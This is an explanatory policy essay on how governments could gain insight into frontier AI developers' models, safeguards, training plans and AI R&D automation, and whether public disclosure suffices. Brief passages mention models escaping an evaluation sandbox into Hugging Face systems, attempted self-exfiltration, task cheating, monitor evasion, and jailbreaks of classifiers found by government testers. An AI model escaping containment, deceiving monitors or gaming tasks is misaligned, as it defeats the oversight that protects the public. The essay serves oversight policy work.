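# Government insight into competing AI developers, and whether industry-wide disclosure is enough for safety

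## Who knows what about frontier AI projects

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a handful, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with several Chinese companies, the best known being DeepSeek, close behind. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and they do most of their work in private. A company's own staff know what its newest model can do, how well they have protected it and what they intend to train next, while everyone else learns only part of this, usually late.

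With earlier technologies the gap was often smaller, at least for governments. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that the US government used to fund and help develop emerging technologies, which gave it insight that it lacks into frontier AI. People who work on AI policy disagree about how to close the gap. Some think safety improves enough if the state of every project becomes widely known to the public and among the companies. Others think governments need their own knowledge of what each company has built and plans to build.

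### From training to release

Developing a model starts with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it handles text, code or images well. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) puts the cost of a frontier run at close to $1 billion. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage and may not know that a run is under way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts news of a new run among the business secrets that a careless disclosure could reveal to competitors.

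The developer then trains the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests, and runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks. This can take months. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4. A few invited testers may see the model during this period, but the public does not.

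Testing overlaps with internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model inside the company, often before release or without any release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a passage revised in 2026, names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have gone through a period of internal deployment. Staff have kinds of access to these models that no customer has. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that may read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. A model can also help build its successors. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

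For outsiders this is the darkest stage. A product on the market generates user reports, press coverage, academic analysis and scrutiny by competitors, whether or not its maker likes it. Internal use generates none of these, Kwon and Casper argue, so information comes out only when the company decides to release it. (Leaks are an exception, and the interview study records that some researchers expect them.)

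Definitions of internal deployment differ. Kwon and Casper count only systems that stay within the organisation. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also buy it. The wider definition seems better for asking who knows what, because a model on public sale may still have permissions inside the company that no outside user can see.

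When a company releases a model, it sells access to it or publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with some of its models. It usually also publishes a system card, which reports test results and known risks. Outsiders can then run their own tests, but the results may be a poor guide to the models the company hasn't released. One researcher in the interview study expected companies to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, meaning trained to imitate them.

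Companies may never release some models. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, but AI Frontiers reported that the company did not intend to release it for months. In the interview study, 20 AI researchers gave a clear answer about what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures against secrecy: the need to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. But companies have an incentive to hold back, because a model that speeds up its owner's research is worth more to the owner if rivals cannot buy it.

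### Who receives the knowledge, and what it rests on

Two questions help to sort what people outside a company know about its projects: who receives the information, and why anyone should believe it.

Public disclosure is information about a developer's models or practices that anyone can read. Peer sharing is information that one developer gives to its competitors but not to the public. Government insight is a government's knowledge of developers' capabilities, safeguards and plans beyond what is public. Three government bodies matter most here:

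- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates frontier models for national security risks; it now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing frontier models and their safeguards.
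- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

A recipient may believe the information on the developer's word alone, or because someone else has measured, inspected or checked the thing it describes. The recipient has independent knowledge only in the second case. Combining the two questions gives six cells.

| Who receives it | On the developer's word | On an independent check |
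|---|---|---|
| The public | Anthropic's figure for how much a new model speeds up its staff | An outside evaluator's published measurement of a model |
| Competitors | A developer's warning to rivals about a weakness it has found | An outside tester's results, given to rivals but not published |
| A government | Confidential risk summaries under Californian law | Government testers' own attacks on non-public safeguards |

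The public learns about frontier AI projects from developers' own reports and from outside evaluations. Anthropic has said publicly that its staff became, on average, four times as productive with a model called Mythos Preview, but nobody outside the company can rerun that comparison. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours. Readers can use that estimate without trusting OpenAI. Other organisations sometimes publish developers' reports about themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, includes OpenAI's description of its own risk management in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, but publication by the OECD does not make that description an independent assessment.

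The competitors' row is harder to fill with examples from practice. CSET suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could help its members share information, including warnings to one another. The clearest example of sharing checked information is a proposal in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Developers would share the results of safety evaluations, including external ones, with governments, independent experts and other developers. A company would receive these reports only if it contributed its own. Details of training runs would go only to governments because they are commercially sensitive.

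California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, so the state learns things the public does not. But Kwon and Casper find that the law does not require developers to submit the underlying evaluation data and has no mechanism for independent verification. A penalty for false statements might make a company more careful about what it writes, but the state would still be relying on the company's own account.

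Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers found vulnerabilities to hidden instructions, ways to slip requests past the filter in cipher, and "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests. The companies then used these findings to strengthen their defences. Because the officials had broken through the filters themselves, they did not have to rely on anyone else's account of the weaknesses.

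A government can have insight into a developer without having independent knowledge, and vice versa. A Californian official who reads a confidential summary has insight, but the information comes from the developer. An official who reads METR's published measurement has independent knowledge, but no more than any other reader. The difference matters most when a developer is mistaken in good faith. If the company has underestimated its own model, its confidential report will contain the same error as its public one, but a competent outside test might catch it.

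An independent test also doesn't necessarily cover all of a company's systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems with which Anthropic monitors and secures its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. His work provides good evidence about the systems he attacked but hardly any about the others. Similarly, a government might test one safeguard thoroughly and still depend on the company's word about whether a stronger model is running elsewhere.

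Governments do not automatically share what they learn with the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the renamed CAISI has stopped releasing its regular safety assessments, though this is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source.

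### How the question arose

For years these distinctions mattered little in practice, because AI laboratories published most of what they did. They came to publish less gradually, and partly by choice. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. By February 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, the company planned to keep publishing little about its models, which other scientists had criticised.

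Elon Musk made the case for government insight at the US governors' summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, in July 2017. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what there was to regulate. Musk replied that government did not yet "even have insight", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. He wanted a regulatory agency that would initially aim to "gain insight into the status of AI activity, make sure the situation is understood", and then make rules to protect public safety. Earlier in the session, he had argued that a company that holds back while its rivals race will lose to them, so a regulator has to be able to slow all of them together. On an earnings call a few weeks later, he said that "insight is different from oversight" (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*).

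OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 24 February 2023, also uses the word "insight". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) Altman wrote that it was important that "major world governments have insight about training runs above a certain scale". He also asked for independent audits before new releases, and called it important to share information about progress with the public. He suggested that developers may at some point need independent review before they start to train a system, and that the most advanced efforts may need to agree to limit the growth of computing power.

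Musk wanted government to understand the whole field before it wrote rules, while Altman tied insight to the size of a training run, which leaves out how a company uses the finished model internally. President Biden's executive order on AI later set a threshold of this kind, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither Musk nor Altman explained how a government would get its insight, or whether a developer's report would be enough.

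### The two positions

Few writers hold either position in pure form. CSET, for example, wants companies to publish a good deal and report the rest to a government body. The dispute is over whether thorough disclosure by companies would be enough.

Some people think safety needs only industry-wide disclosure, meaning that all the main developers disclose publicly and share with their peers, so that the state of every project is broadly known. They argue that many readers will find more than one agency can. If companies publish their methods of risk assessment with enough evidence from tests, outside experts can form their own opinions, and anyone can later compare a company's conduct with its statements. Developers that want to be seen as the most responsible have a reason to match the best practice others disclose, and a company that learns of a new danger from a competitor can revise its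 own safeguards. Governments can read what is disclosed too. CSET would route some material through government, but it grants that there are strong reasons to publish even relatively sensitive findings, since civil society can then respond, and that too much government secrecy could breed mistrust between countries. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports state laws built around transparency and public reporting as steps towards a federal framework.

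Supporters of separate government access argue that governments need information companies will not publish. Details of unreleased models, security arrangements and future training runs could help competitors or thieves, so even a company willing to disclose has reason to withhold them, but they bear directly on the dangers a government would have to prepare for. AI Frontiers describes US policymakers as "flying blind" on this undisclosed work, and would require companies to tell the government more about their most capable internal systems. Governments can also test models using classified data and expertise that the public lacks. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill of November 2026 would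 require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. Others in this camp care more about proof than access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. Collecting confidential reports would not be enough to meet that objection.

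## What a regulator would need to know

How much a government needs to know about frontier developers depends on what it might do with the knowledge. A regulator that learns of a new model can warn people outside the company, prepare defences, demand stronger safeguards, delay the release, or leave the developer alone. These choices require different information, and some require much more advance notice than others.

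| Decision | Facts it depends on | When the regulator needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Warn hospitals, banks or software makers | What the model can do that earlier ones could not, and who will soon have it | Weeks before release, or at once after a theft |
| Prepare defences | What models will probably do in the next year, and when the public will get them | Months ahead |
| Demand safeguards | Which safeguards exist, and how much effort defeats them | Before wide use, inside the company or outside |
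| Delay a release | The danger that remains with safeguards in place, the planned date, and how close rivals are | Before the developer commits to a date |
| Do nothing | Test results thorough enough that a clean result means something | Throughout |

Delay is probably the hardest of these. Suppose a delay deprives society of benefits worth C, and lowers the probability of a disaster that would do harm L by p. The delay is worthwhile if p is greater than C/L. If the disaster would do 200 times as much harm as the delay, the regulator should delay whenever doing so lowers the risk by more than half a percentage point. No regulator will have good estimates of C and L, but the formula still helps in deciding which facts to collect. A fact is worth collecting if it could move the estimate of p from one side of C/L to the other. Facts about the model's capabilities and safeguards could do that.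 So could the state of a competitor's project, because if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, holding this one back for a month hardly lowers the risk.

A regulator also needs evidence to decide not to act. If it hears from developers only when something has gone wrong, it can't tell a safe model from one that nobody tested properly.

### The best model inside the company

A regulator needs to know about a developer's most capable model, whether or not it is public. The developer could run its best internal and best public models on a fixed set of tests and report the scores side by side. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, a set of problems in AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. They also suggest that developers describe any step change in a dangerous capability such as cyber-offence.

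The gap between internal and public models is easier to act on when expressed as a length of time. If, hypothetically, an internal model scores 60, the best public model scores 45, and public models have been gaining five points a month, the public will probably have something similar in about three months. Defenders would then have roughly three months to prepare.

A score does not by itself show how close a model is to being dangerous. To address this, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), a paper from the AI safety group Apollo Research, proposes breaking each dangerous capability into the lesser abilities that come before it. For example, finding known flaws in a small program might be an early step towards breaking into a defended network. Developers would agree in advance on "zones" that run from these early steps to a red line, a level of risk that nobody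 should accept without adequate safeguards. They would then tell a government AI safety institute when an internal test first showed a model reaching each step.

The main advantage of this scheme is its timing. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary agreements they reviewed required developers to share information about dangerous capabilities before deployment. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card until August. Later that year, it released o1-preview and its system card on the same day, which was better but still gave defenders no time to prepare before release.

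Developers need to report early steps when they discover them. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting routine scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, since it records only what the testers managed to get the model to do. A developer that wants to report low scores can do so without lying, by putting little effort into the test. The regulator should therefore get the hours and computing power spent on each test along with the result. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve, because near the top of the scale even a large improvement moves the score very little. Charnock and colleagues warn that their two benchmarks may be close to saturation for the most capable models. The measured gap between internal and public models can also mislead, because a public model that refuses dangerous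 requests will score badly on dangerous tasks it could do.

### Training runs and release dates

Test scores describe existing models, so a government that wants to prepare defences months ahead also needs to know what developers plan. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe current and upcoming training runs to government in some detail, including architecture, data, computing power and training objectives. A regulator could make most of its decisions with much less: the planned number of computing operations, the start and end dates, and the earliest dates for internal use and for release. A developer could file these before a run starts and again whenever a date moves by more than a couple of weeks.

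Release dates are especially useful when the government wants to run its own tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The law would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under a rule like this, an agency that learns of a model late, or of three models in the same week, may lose its chance to test.

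Plans are weaker evidence than results, because training runs fail, dates slip, and a developer may report the date it hopes for. Computing power is also a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026). ARI's proposal would cover developers that have started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, but ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually to define frontier models by capability. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run of about 10²⁵ operations would produce what once took 10²⁶, and nobody would have to report it.

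A model can also do more if its owner gives it more computing power when it runs, so Charnock and colleagues would ask what share of the computing power a company uses to run models internally goes to models doing privileged work. A jump in that share might be an early sign that the developer has found its newest model worth using on its own research.

### How much of the research AI does

AI R&D automation is the share of a developer's own AI research and engineering that its AI systems do. A regulator needs to track it partly because it affects how quickly the rest of a developer's reports goes out of date. ARI gives this as one reason to treat the subject separately, because faster research could bring forward every other danger and outpace the government's cycle of setting and checking standards. It adds that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, and that evidence on whether automation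 leads to runaway progress or stalls is accumulating inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

Developers have published some of this evidence. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported two disclosures by leading laboratories in one week of September 2026. That month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published figures from what it calls an R&D Automation Index. The index is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" while people supervise. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

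The index is useful because it gives two readings from one company, six months apart. A rise of at least 26-fold in that time, if it was steady, means that the share multiplied by about five each quarter. A regulator with quarterly returns would have seen roughly 1%, 5% and 26%, and each return would have been badly out of date before the next arrived. (The share can't go above 100%, so growth at this rate has to end soon.)

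It is much less clear what 26% means. If Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take an hour and people lead 74 that each take eight hours, Claude's share is 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude instantly did the work that now fills 26% of all working hours, and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect might be larger, since Claude may also help with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking Claude's work.

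The index could also rise without any change in the work, because a newer rating model might score the same work higher than an older one would. Anthropic could test for this by having the August rater score the February work again. Modest rating errors probably don't explain a change as large as the one Anthropic reported, but they could easily matter when the next change is only a few percentage points, or when comparing Anthropic with a competitor that defines "lead" differently.

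ARI tries to avoid these problems by starting with quantities an outsider could audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of activity. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researcher time the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. They would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change, as American public companies do with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This seems better than relying on a self-defined index, although computing power doesn't always reflect how important the work is. A coding agent that rewrites a crucial part of the training software may use far less of it than a routine automated search over settings.

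A regulator also needs to know how closely people check the work. Charnock and colleagues ask what proportion of changes to a developer's training pipeline human experts review, and by what methods. ARI would also test whether the review is meaningful. Reviewers must be able to step in before an output enters the wider work, and must have enough time and information to judge it. A high review rate can hide a failure to meet these conditions. If 20 reviewers each spend 30 hours a week checking a weekly total of 10,000 changes, the developer can truthfully report that people review every change, even though each change gets an average of only 3.6 minutes.

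In August 2026, George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a narrower proposal in the House, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Their bill would let federal evaluators ask developers how much work they estimate is completed without human review, and how they made the estimate. Participation would be voluntary. Asking for the methods is sensible, because without them an official can't tell whether two companies' percentages measure the same thing.

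OpenAI proposes that developers share measurements of "recursive self-improvement", its term for AI speeding up AI development, with CAISI. It concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure this yet and asks CAISI to develop one urgently. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on measurement methods and thresholds. The complaint is fair, although ARI also leaves its detailed measurement rules to the regulator.

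Without agreed measures, some policies can't work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider how the United States might slow AI development if it ever had to. They would set thresholds in advance for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources away from its most dangerous research. They are unsure whether such pacing would do more good than harm. But a government that wanted the option would need a number that means the same thing at every company, and would need to start collecting it in advance.

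### Safeguards and the security of model weights

A regulator can learn little about the strength of a developer's safeguards from a list of them. It would be more useful to know how many hours skilled attackers needed to get past them, how often the attack then worked, and how long the developer took to fix the gap. Charnock and colleagues ask for something similar for internal models, including whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors consistently. The regulator should get results before a model goes into wide use and after any substantial change to its safeguards. If someone finds an attack that works across many requests, the regulator should hear about it immediately.

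The figures apply only to the version that the testers attacked. Employees may have access to a version that complies with any request, without the filter that protects the public product. A thief who copies a model's weights also gets the model without its filters. OpenAI recommends that federal agencies assess systems as deployed, with their safeguards, before using them. That is reasonable for a department deciding whether to use a product, but a regulator concerned about theft needs to know what the model can do without the filters.

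The regulator also has to know how hard the model weights would be to steal. A developer could report how many people and automated agents have access to them, what kind of attacker its defences should stop, and how long its staff took to notice the last simulated break-in. Quarterly reports might be enough for these, provided the developer reports any real breach immediately. A year with no reported breaches is weak evidence of good security, because a company that had missed a theft would also report none.

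Some of this information would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. They think a developer can usually describe its alignment practices without exposing a weakness, but should share the details of a monitoring system only with regulators and trusted outsiders.

### Incidents and near misses

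Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up, holds more than 2,000 reports but covers only tangible harms from deployed systems. It leaves out near misses, dangerous events in which luck or a safeguard prevented harm. For a rare disaster, near misses may be nearly all the evidence there is. A near miss inside a developer might be a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems or cheating badly on its assigned task.

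The proposals differ on which incidents developers should have to report. Kolt and colleagues include near misses. OpenAI would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which, read narrowly, might leave out incidents during evaluations. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ARI defines deployment more broadly, to include a developer's own use of its models, but even this definition might not cover a test unless the rule names it.

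Developers need to report serious incidents within hours or days. They could report lesser ones in a quarterly count by type and severity, with the time they took to notice each. The regulator also needs a measure of use, such as hours of agent work, to compare incident rates. For example, a developer that reports 12 incidents in three million hours has three times as many incidents as one that reports four in 200,000 hours, but its rate is four per million hours, compared with 20.

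Even a proper rate can mislead, because a company that monitors its models more closely will find more to report. If the regulator or the press treats a high number as proof of carelessness, developers will learn to monitor less closely. Charnock and colleagues worry that pressure to publish could discourage self-scrutiny in general. As a partial remedy, ARI proposes penalizing developers for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

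### Resources given to safety

None of the 15 questions in Charnock and colleagues' table covers how many people or how much computing power a developer devotes to safety. A fall in either may warn a regulator earlier than results do, because it can happen months before anything goes wrong. There is a case for leaving these resources out, since a small, excellent team may achieve more than a large one.

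Testing time is probably the most informative thing a developer can report. It can disclose how many days it plans to leave between the end of training and the release, how many it actually left, and which tests it finished. It can report the same for internal use. Before it gave its staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether the model was misaligned, meaning whether it would pursue aims its developers didn't intend. An outsider can't tell from this figure alone whether 24 hours was enough, but comparing it with the figures for earlier models and other companies would make it more informative.

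Spending on safety is harder to measure because it depends heavily on what gets labelled as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Kolt and colleagues encounter this overlap when they try to separate information about development from information about mitigation, and they leave the line between the two imprecise. A regulator could make relabelling harder by counting narrower things, such as computing hours spent on dangerous-capability tests or the number of staff who work only on those tests. Quarterly figures would be enough, with a separate notice when a developer shortens the tests for a model it is already preparing to release.

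### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | Main subject | Who would receive sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Development, risks and mitigations | Governments; risks and mitigations also go to contributing developers and independent experts |
| Pistillo and Stix | Early steps towards dangerous capabilities | AI safety institutes, which would exchange them with one another |
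| Charnock and colleagues | Models doing privileged work inside the company | Regulators and trusted outside evaluators |
| OpenAI | Severe risks, with measurements of AI-assisted development | CAISI and assessors that it certifies |
| ARI | Safety frameworks, with separate filings on AI R&D automation | The federal government |

Some of the disagreement arises because the papers address somewhat different problems. Charnock and colleagues want a list that companies would accept. They pick out four items they think offer large benefits with little burden: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards protect them, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training pipeline humans review. These would help a regulator decide whether to demand safeguards, but would help much less with preparing defences, because none of them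 gives the date or size of the next model.

ARI is more willing to impose duties. In October 2026 it proposed a further framework. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, and that a task force under Jay Clayton was then shaping the government's relations with developers. The filing rules described above come from the August blueprint, which would keep most filings confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would also publish a yearly report combining the developers' data.

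OpenAI and ARI disagree most sharply about what the government may do with its knowledge. OpenAI would let CAISI evaluate models and recommend mitigations, but the developer would still decide whether to release. ARI would let named senior officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The power to halt requires much better information than the power to advise, which can be used on a suspicion. Officials with three days to prepare for a judge would need capability results, safeguard tests and release plans already on file.

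Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving these reports also needs to be able to keep them secure, understand them, act on them and stay impartial. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the parts they know best. This could bring more expertise to each report, but it could also leave nobody with a full picture of any one company, let alone several.

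### What only a comparison shows

Some facts, most obviously the size of one developer's lead over another, don't appear in any single developer's files. Company A may have the better public model while company B has the better internal one, and both may be unaware of it. A regulator deciding whether to delay A's release needs to know how soon B could offer the same capability, which requires results from both companies' internal models on the same tests.

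A regulator would also need to know which weaknesses developers share. If one trick defeats the filters at three companies out of four, the cause is probably a method they have in common, and repairing one company's filter won't solve the problem. An organisation with access to several developers can find this out, even if it isn't a government. Charnock and colleagues cite a risk report in which METR compared internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the first such comparison across companies. All four had let METR examine their strongest internal models.

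Comparison can also help where a regulator doesn't know what good performance looks like. The economist Andrei Shleifer worked out a version of this idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He considered a set of identical local monopolies. Each can spend an amount R(c) to bring its cost per unit down to c, but the regulator doesn't know how much cost-cutting is possible. If the regulator sets each firm's price equal to that firm's own cost, a firm that becomes more efficient just gets a lower price, so it has no reason to bother. Shleifer's regulator instead sets the price for firm i at the average cost of all the others:

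pᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ cⱼ, summed over every firm j other than i.

The regulator sets each firm's price at the average of the other firms' costs, and reimburses its spending on cost reduction at the average of what the others spent. A firm's own cost has no effect on its price, so it keeps whatever it saves. Each firm therefore cuts costs until a further saving on its output would no longer cover the extra spending, which is the efficient point. The regulator does not need to know how the firms cut their costs to get this result.

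An AI regulator is in a similar position with testing. It may not know how many days a proper safety test takes, but if four developers spend about 50 days and a fifth spends 15, it has reason to ask the fifth why. There may be a good reason, such as the model being only a small update, and Shleifer would have the regulator adjust for observable differences between firms.

The analogy is imperfect because a firm's costs are in its accounts, while nobody can look up how safe a model is. Shleifer also recognised that firms could collude to defeat the yardstick, which is easier when there are few of them. Even without collusion, if every developer halves its testing, each will look normal beside the others. Charnock and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a company points to a competitor's weaker practices as proof that its own are good enough. So a regulator that compares developers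 also needs a fixed minimum. ARI would supply one by forbidding each new round of standards from lowering the previous round's safety margins.

A hypothetical example shows what a regulator might gain from reading different developers' returns together. Two developers, A and B, file returns at the end of March, June and September. Each return gives the planned release date of the developer's next major model and the number of days set aside for safety testing.

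| Return | A's release date | A's testing | B's release date | B's testing | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 15 February | 56 days | 10 January | 50 days | 36 days |
| June | 20 January | 50 days | 20 December | 45 days | 31 days |
| September | 5 December | 44 days | 1 December | 39 days | 4 days |

An official who reads only A's returns sees that A cut its testing by six days in each of two quarters and explained that its test software now runs faster. B cut five days and then six, and explained that its new model closely resembles the last one. Both explanations are plausible, and neither developer has done anything that would justify an investigation. But an official who reads both sets of returns can see that both developers have cut their testing by more than a fifth in six months, while the gap between their release dates has shrunk from 36 days to four.

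Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the developers are cutting tests to beat each other to release. Suppose also that a developer under such pressure would make cuts like these 70% of the time, and a developer under no pressure 25% of the time. Her estimate should rise to about 24% after she reads one company's returns and about 47% after she reads both. This calculation assumes that the two cuts have no common cause other than pressure, which may be wrong, since both companies might have bought the same faster testing tools. On the other hand, it leaves out the converging dates, which make pressure more likely.

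At 47% she shouldn't accuse anyone, but she has good reason to ask both companies which tests they planned in March and which they plan now. If the lists match and the tests just run faster, she can stop there. If some tests have been dropped, she can ask both developers to restore them at the same time, so that neither falls behind the other by agreeing.

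## Whether disclosure to the public is enough

If developers published their quarterly returns instead of filing them with a regulator, anyone could compare them, and a government would have much less need for files of its own. The argument for relying on publication has four premises:

1. Developers publish the facts that matter for safety.
2. Outsiders can tell whether what they publish is true.
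3. Experts, journalists, investors and voters act on it.
4. Their pressure changes what developers do before a disaster happens.

Publication leads to a correction only if all four premises hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, that would happen in only about 41% of cases. But the premises support one another, since a developer that expects outsiders to check its claims has more reason to make true ones.

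Anthropic, a frontier developer, has argued for a version of this approach. Its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes disclosure requirements for the largest developers as an interim step while companies, governments and academics work out safety standards and evaluation methods. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that if capabilities advance quickly, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately. It reports that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which is Transformer's main funder, fears companies will end up breaking their safety policies, at least in spirit, because they won't have time to prepare safeguards. Outsiders can catch a company doing this only if they can see both its policy and its conduct.

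### Why silence can be bad news

A company may publish bad news even though it has no obvious reason to, so the first premise is stronger than it looks. Some laws now compel publication, but the theoretical case doesn't depend on them. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed this for a seller that knows the quality of its product and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Buyers know that the seller has this proof. The seller can stay silent, but it can't lie.

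Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know these five scores but not who got which, and they trust each developer in proportion to the score they think it got. If nobody publishes, customers assume each developer scored the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. Customers then work out that the developers that haven't published average 40, which gives the developer with 60 a reason to publish too.

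| Scores of the silent developers | What customers assume about them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. Eventually only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Customers therefore learn every score without any government requiring publication.

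Unravelling happens only if readers are suspicious. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a single interested party can mislead a decision-maker who believes what he hears, by choosing which facts to present. But several parties with opposed interests can still lead him to the right decision, provided that whenever he is about to choose wrongly, someone who would benefit from the right choice knows the facts and can prove them.

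For example, suppose developer A tells a credulous official that its model passed nine safety tests, but leaves out a tenth that it failed. The official is about to approve the release. If a rival, B, can prove the failure and would gain from a delay, B will tell the official. The official doesn't have to be clever, or even know that there were ten tests.

### Where frontier AI departs from the theory

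Developers can prove some of their claims easily. If a company releases a model and reports its score on a public test, anyone can run the test again. It is much harder to prove that no tester, however skilled, could get dangerous help from a model. Claims about how a company supervises an internal model are harder still to prove, because outsiders can't see either the model or the supervision.

Disclosure also harms a developer when it gives competitors or attackers useful information. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that such harm can stop unravelling partway. In the example above, suppose the harm from publishing is equivalent to 25 points of trust for each developer. If all of them start out silent, the developer with 100 publishes, since 75 is better than 60. The silent developers now average 50, so the developer with 80 also publishes and nets 55. The average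 falls to 40, but the developer with 60 would net only 35 by publishing, so it stays silent and the process stops. Customers now give each of the three silent developers 40 points of trust, which is twice what the worst of them deserves.

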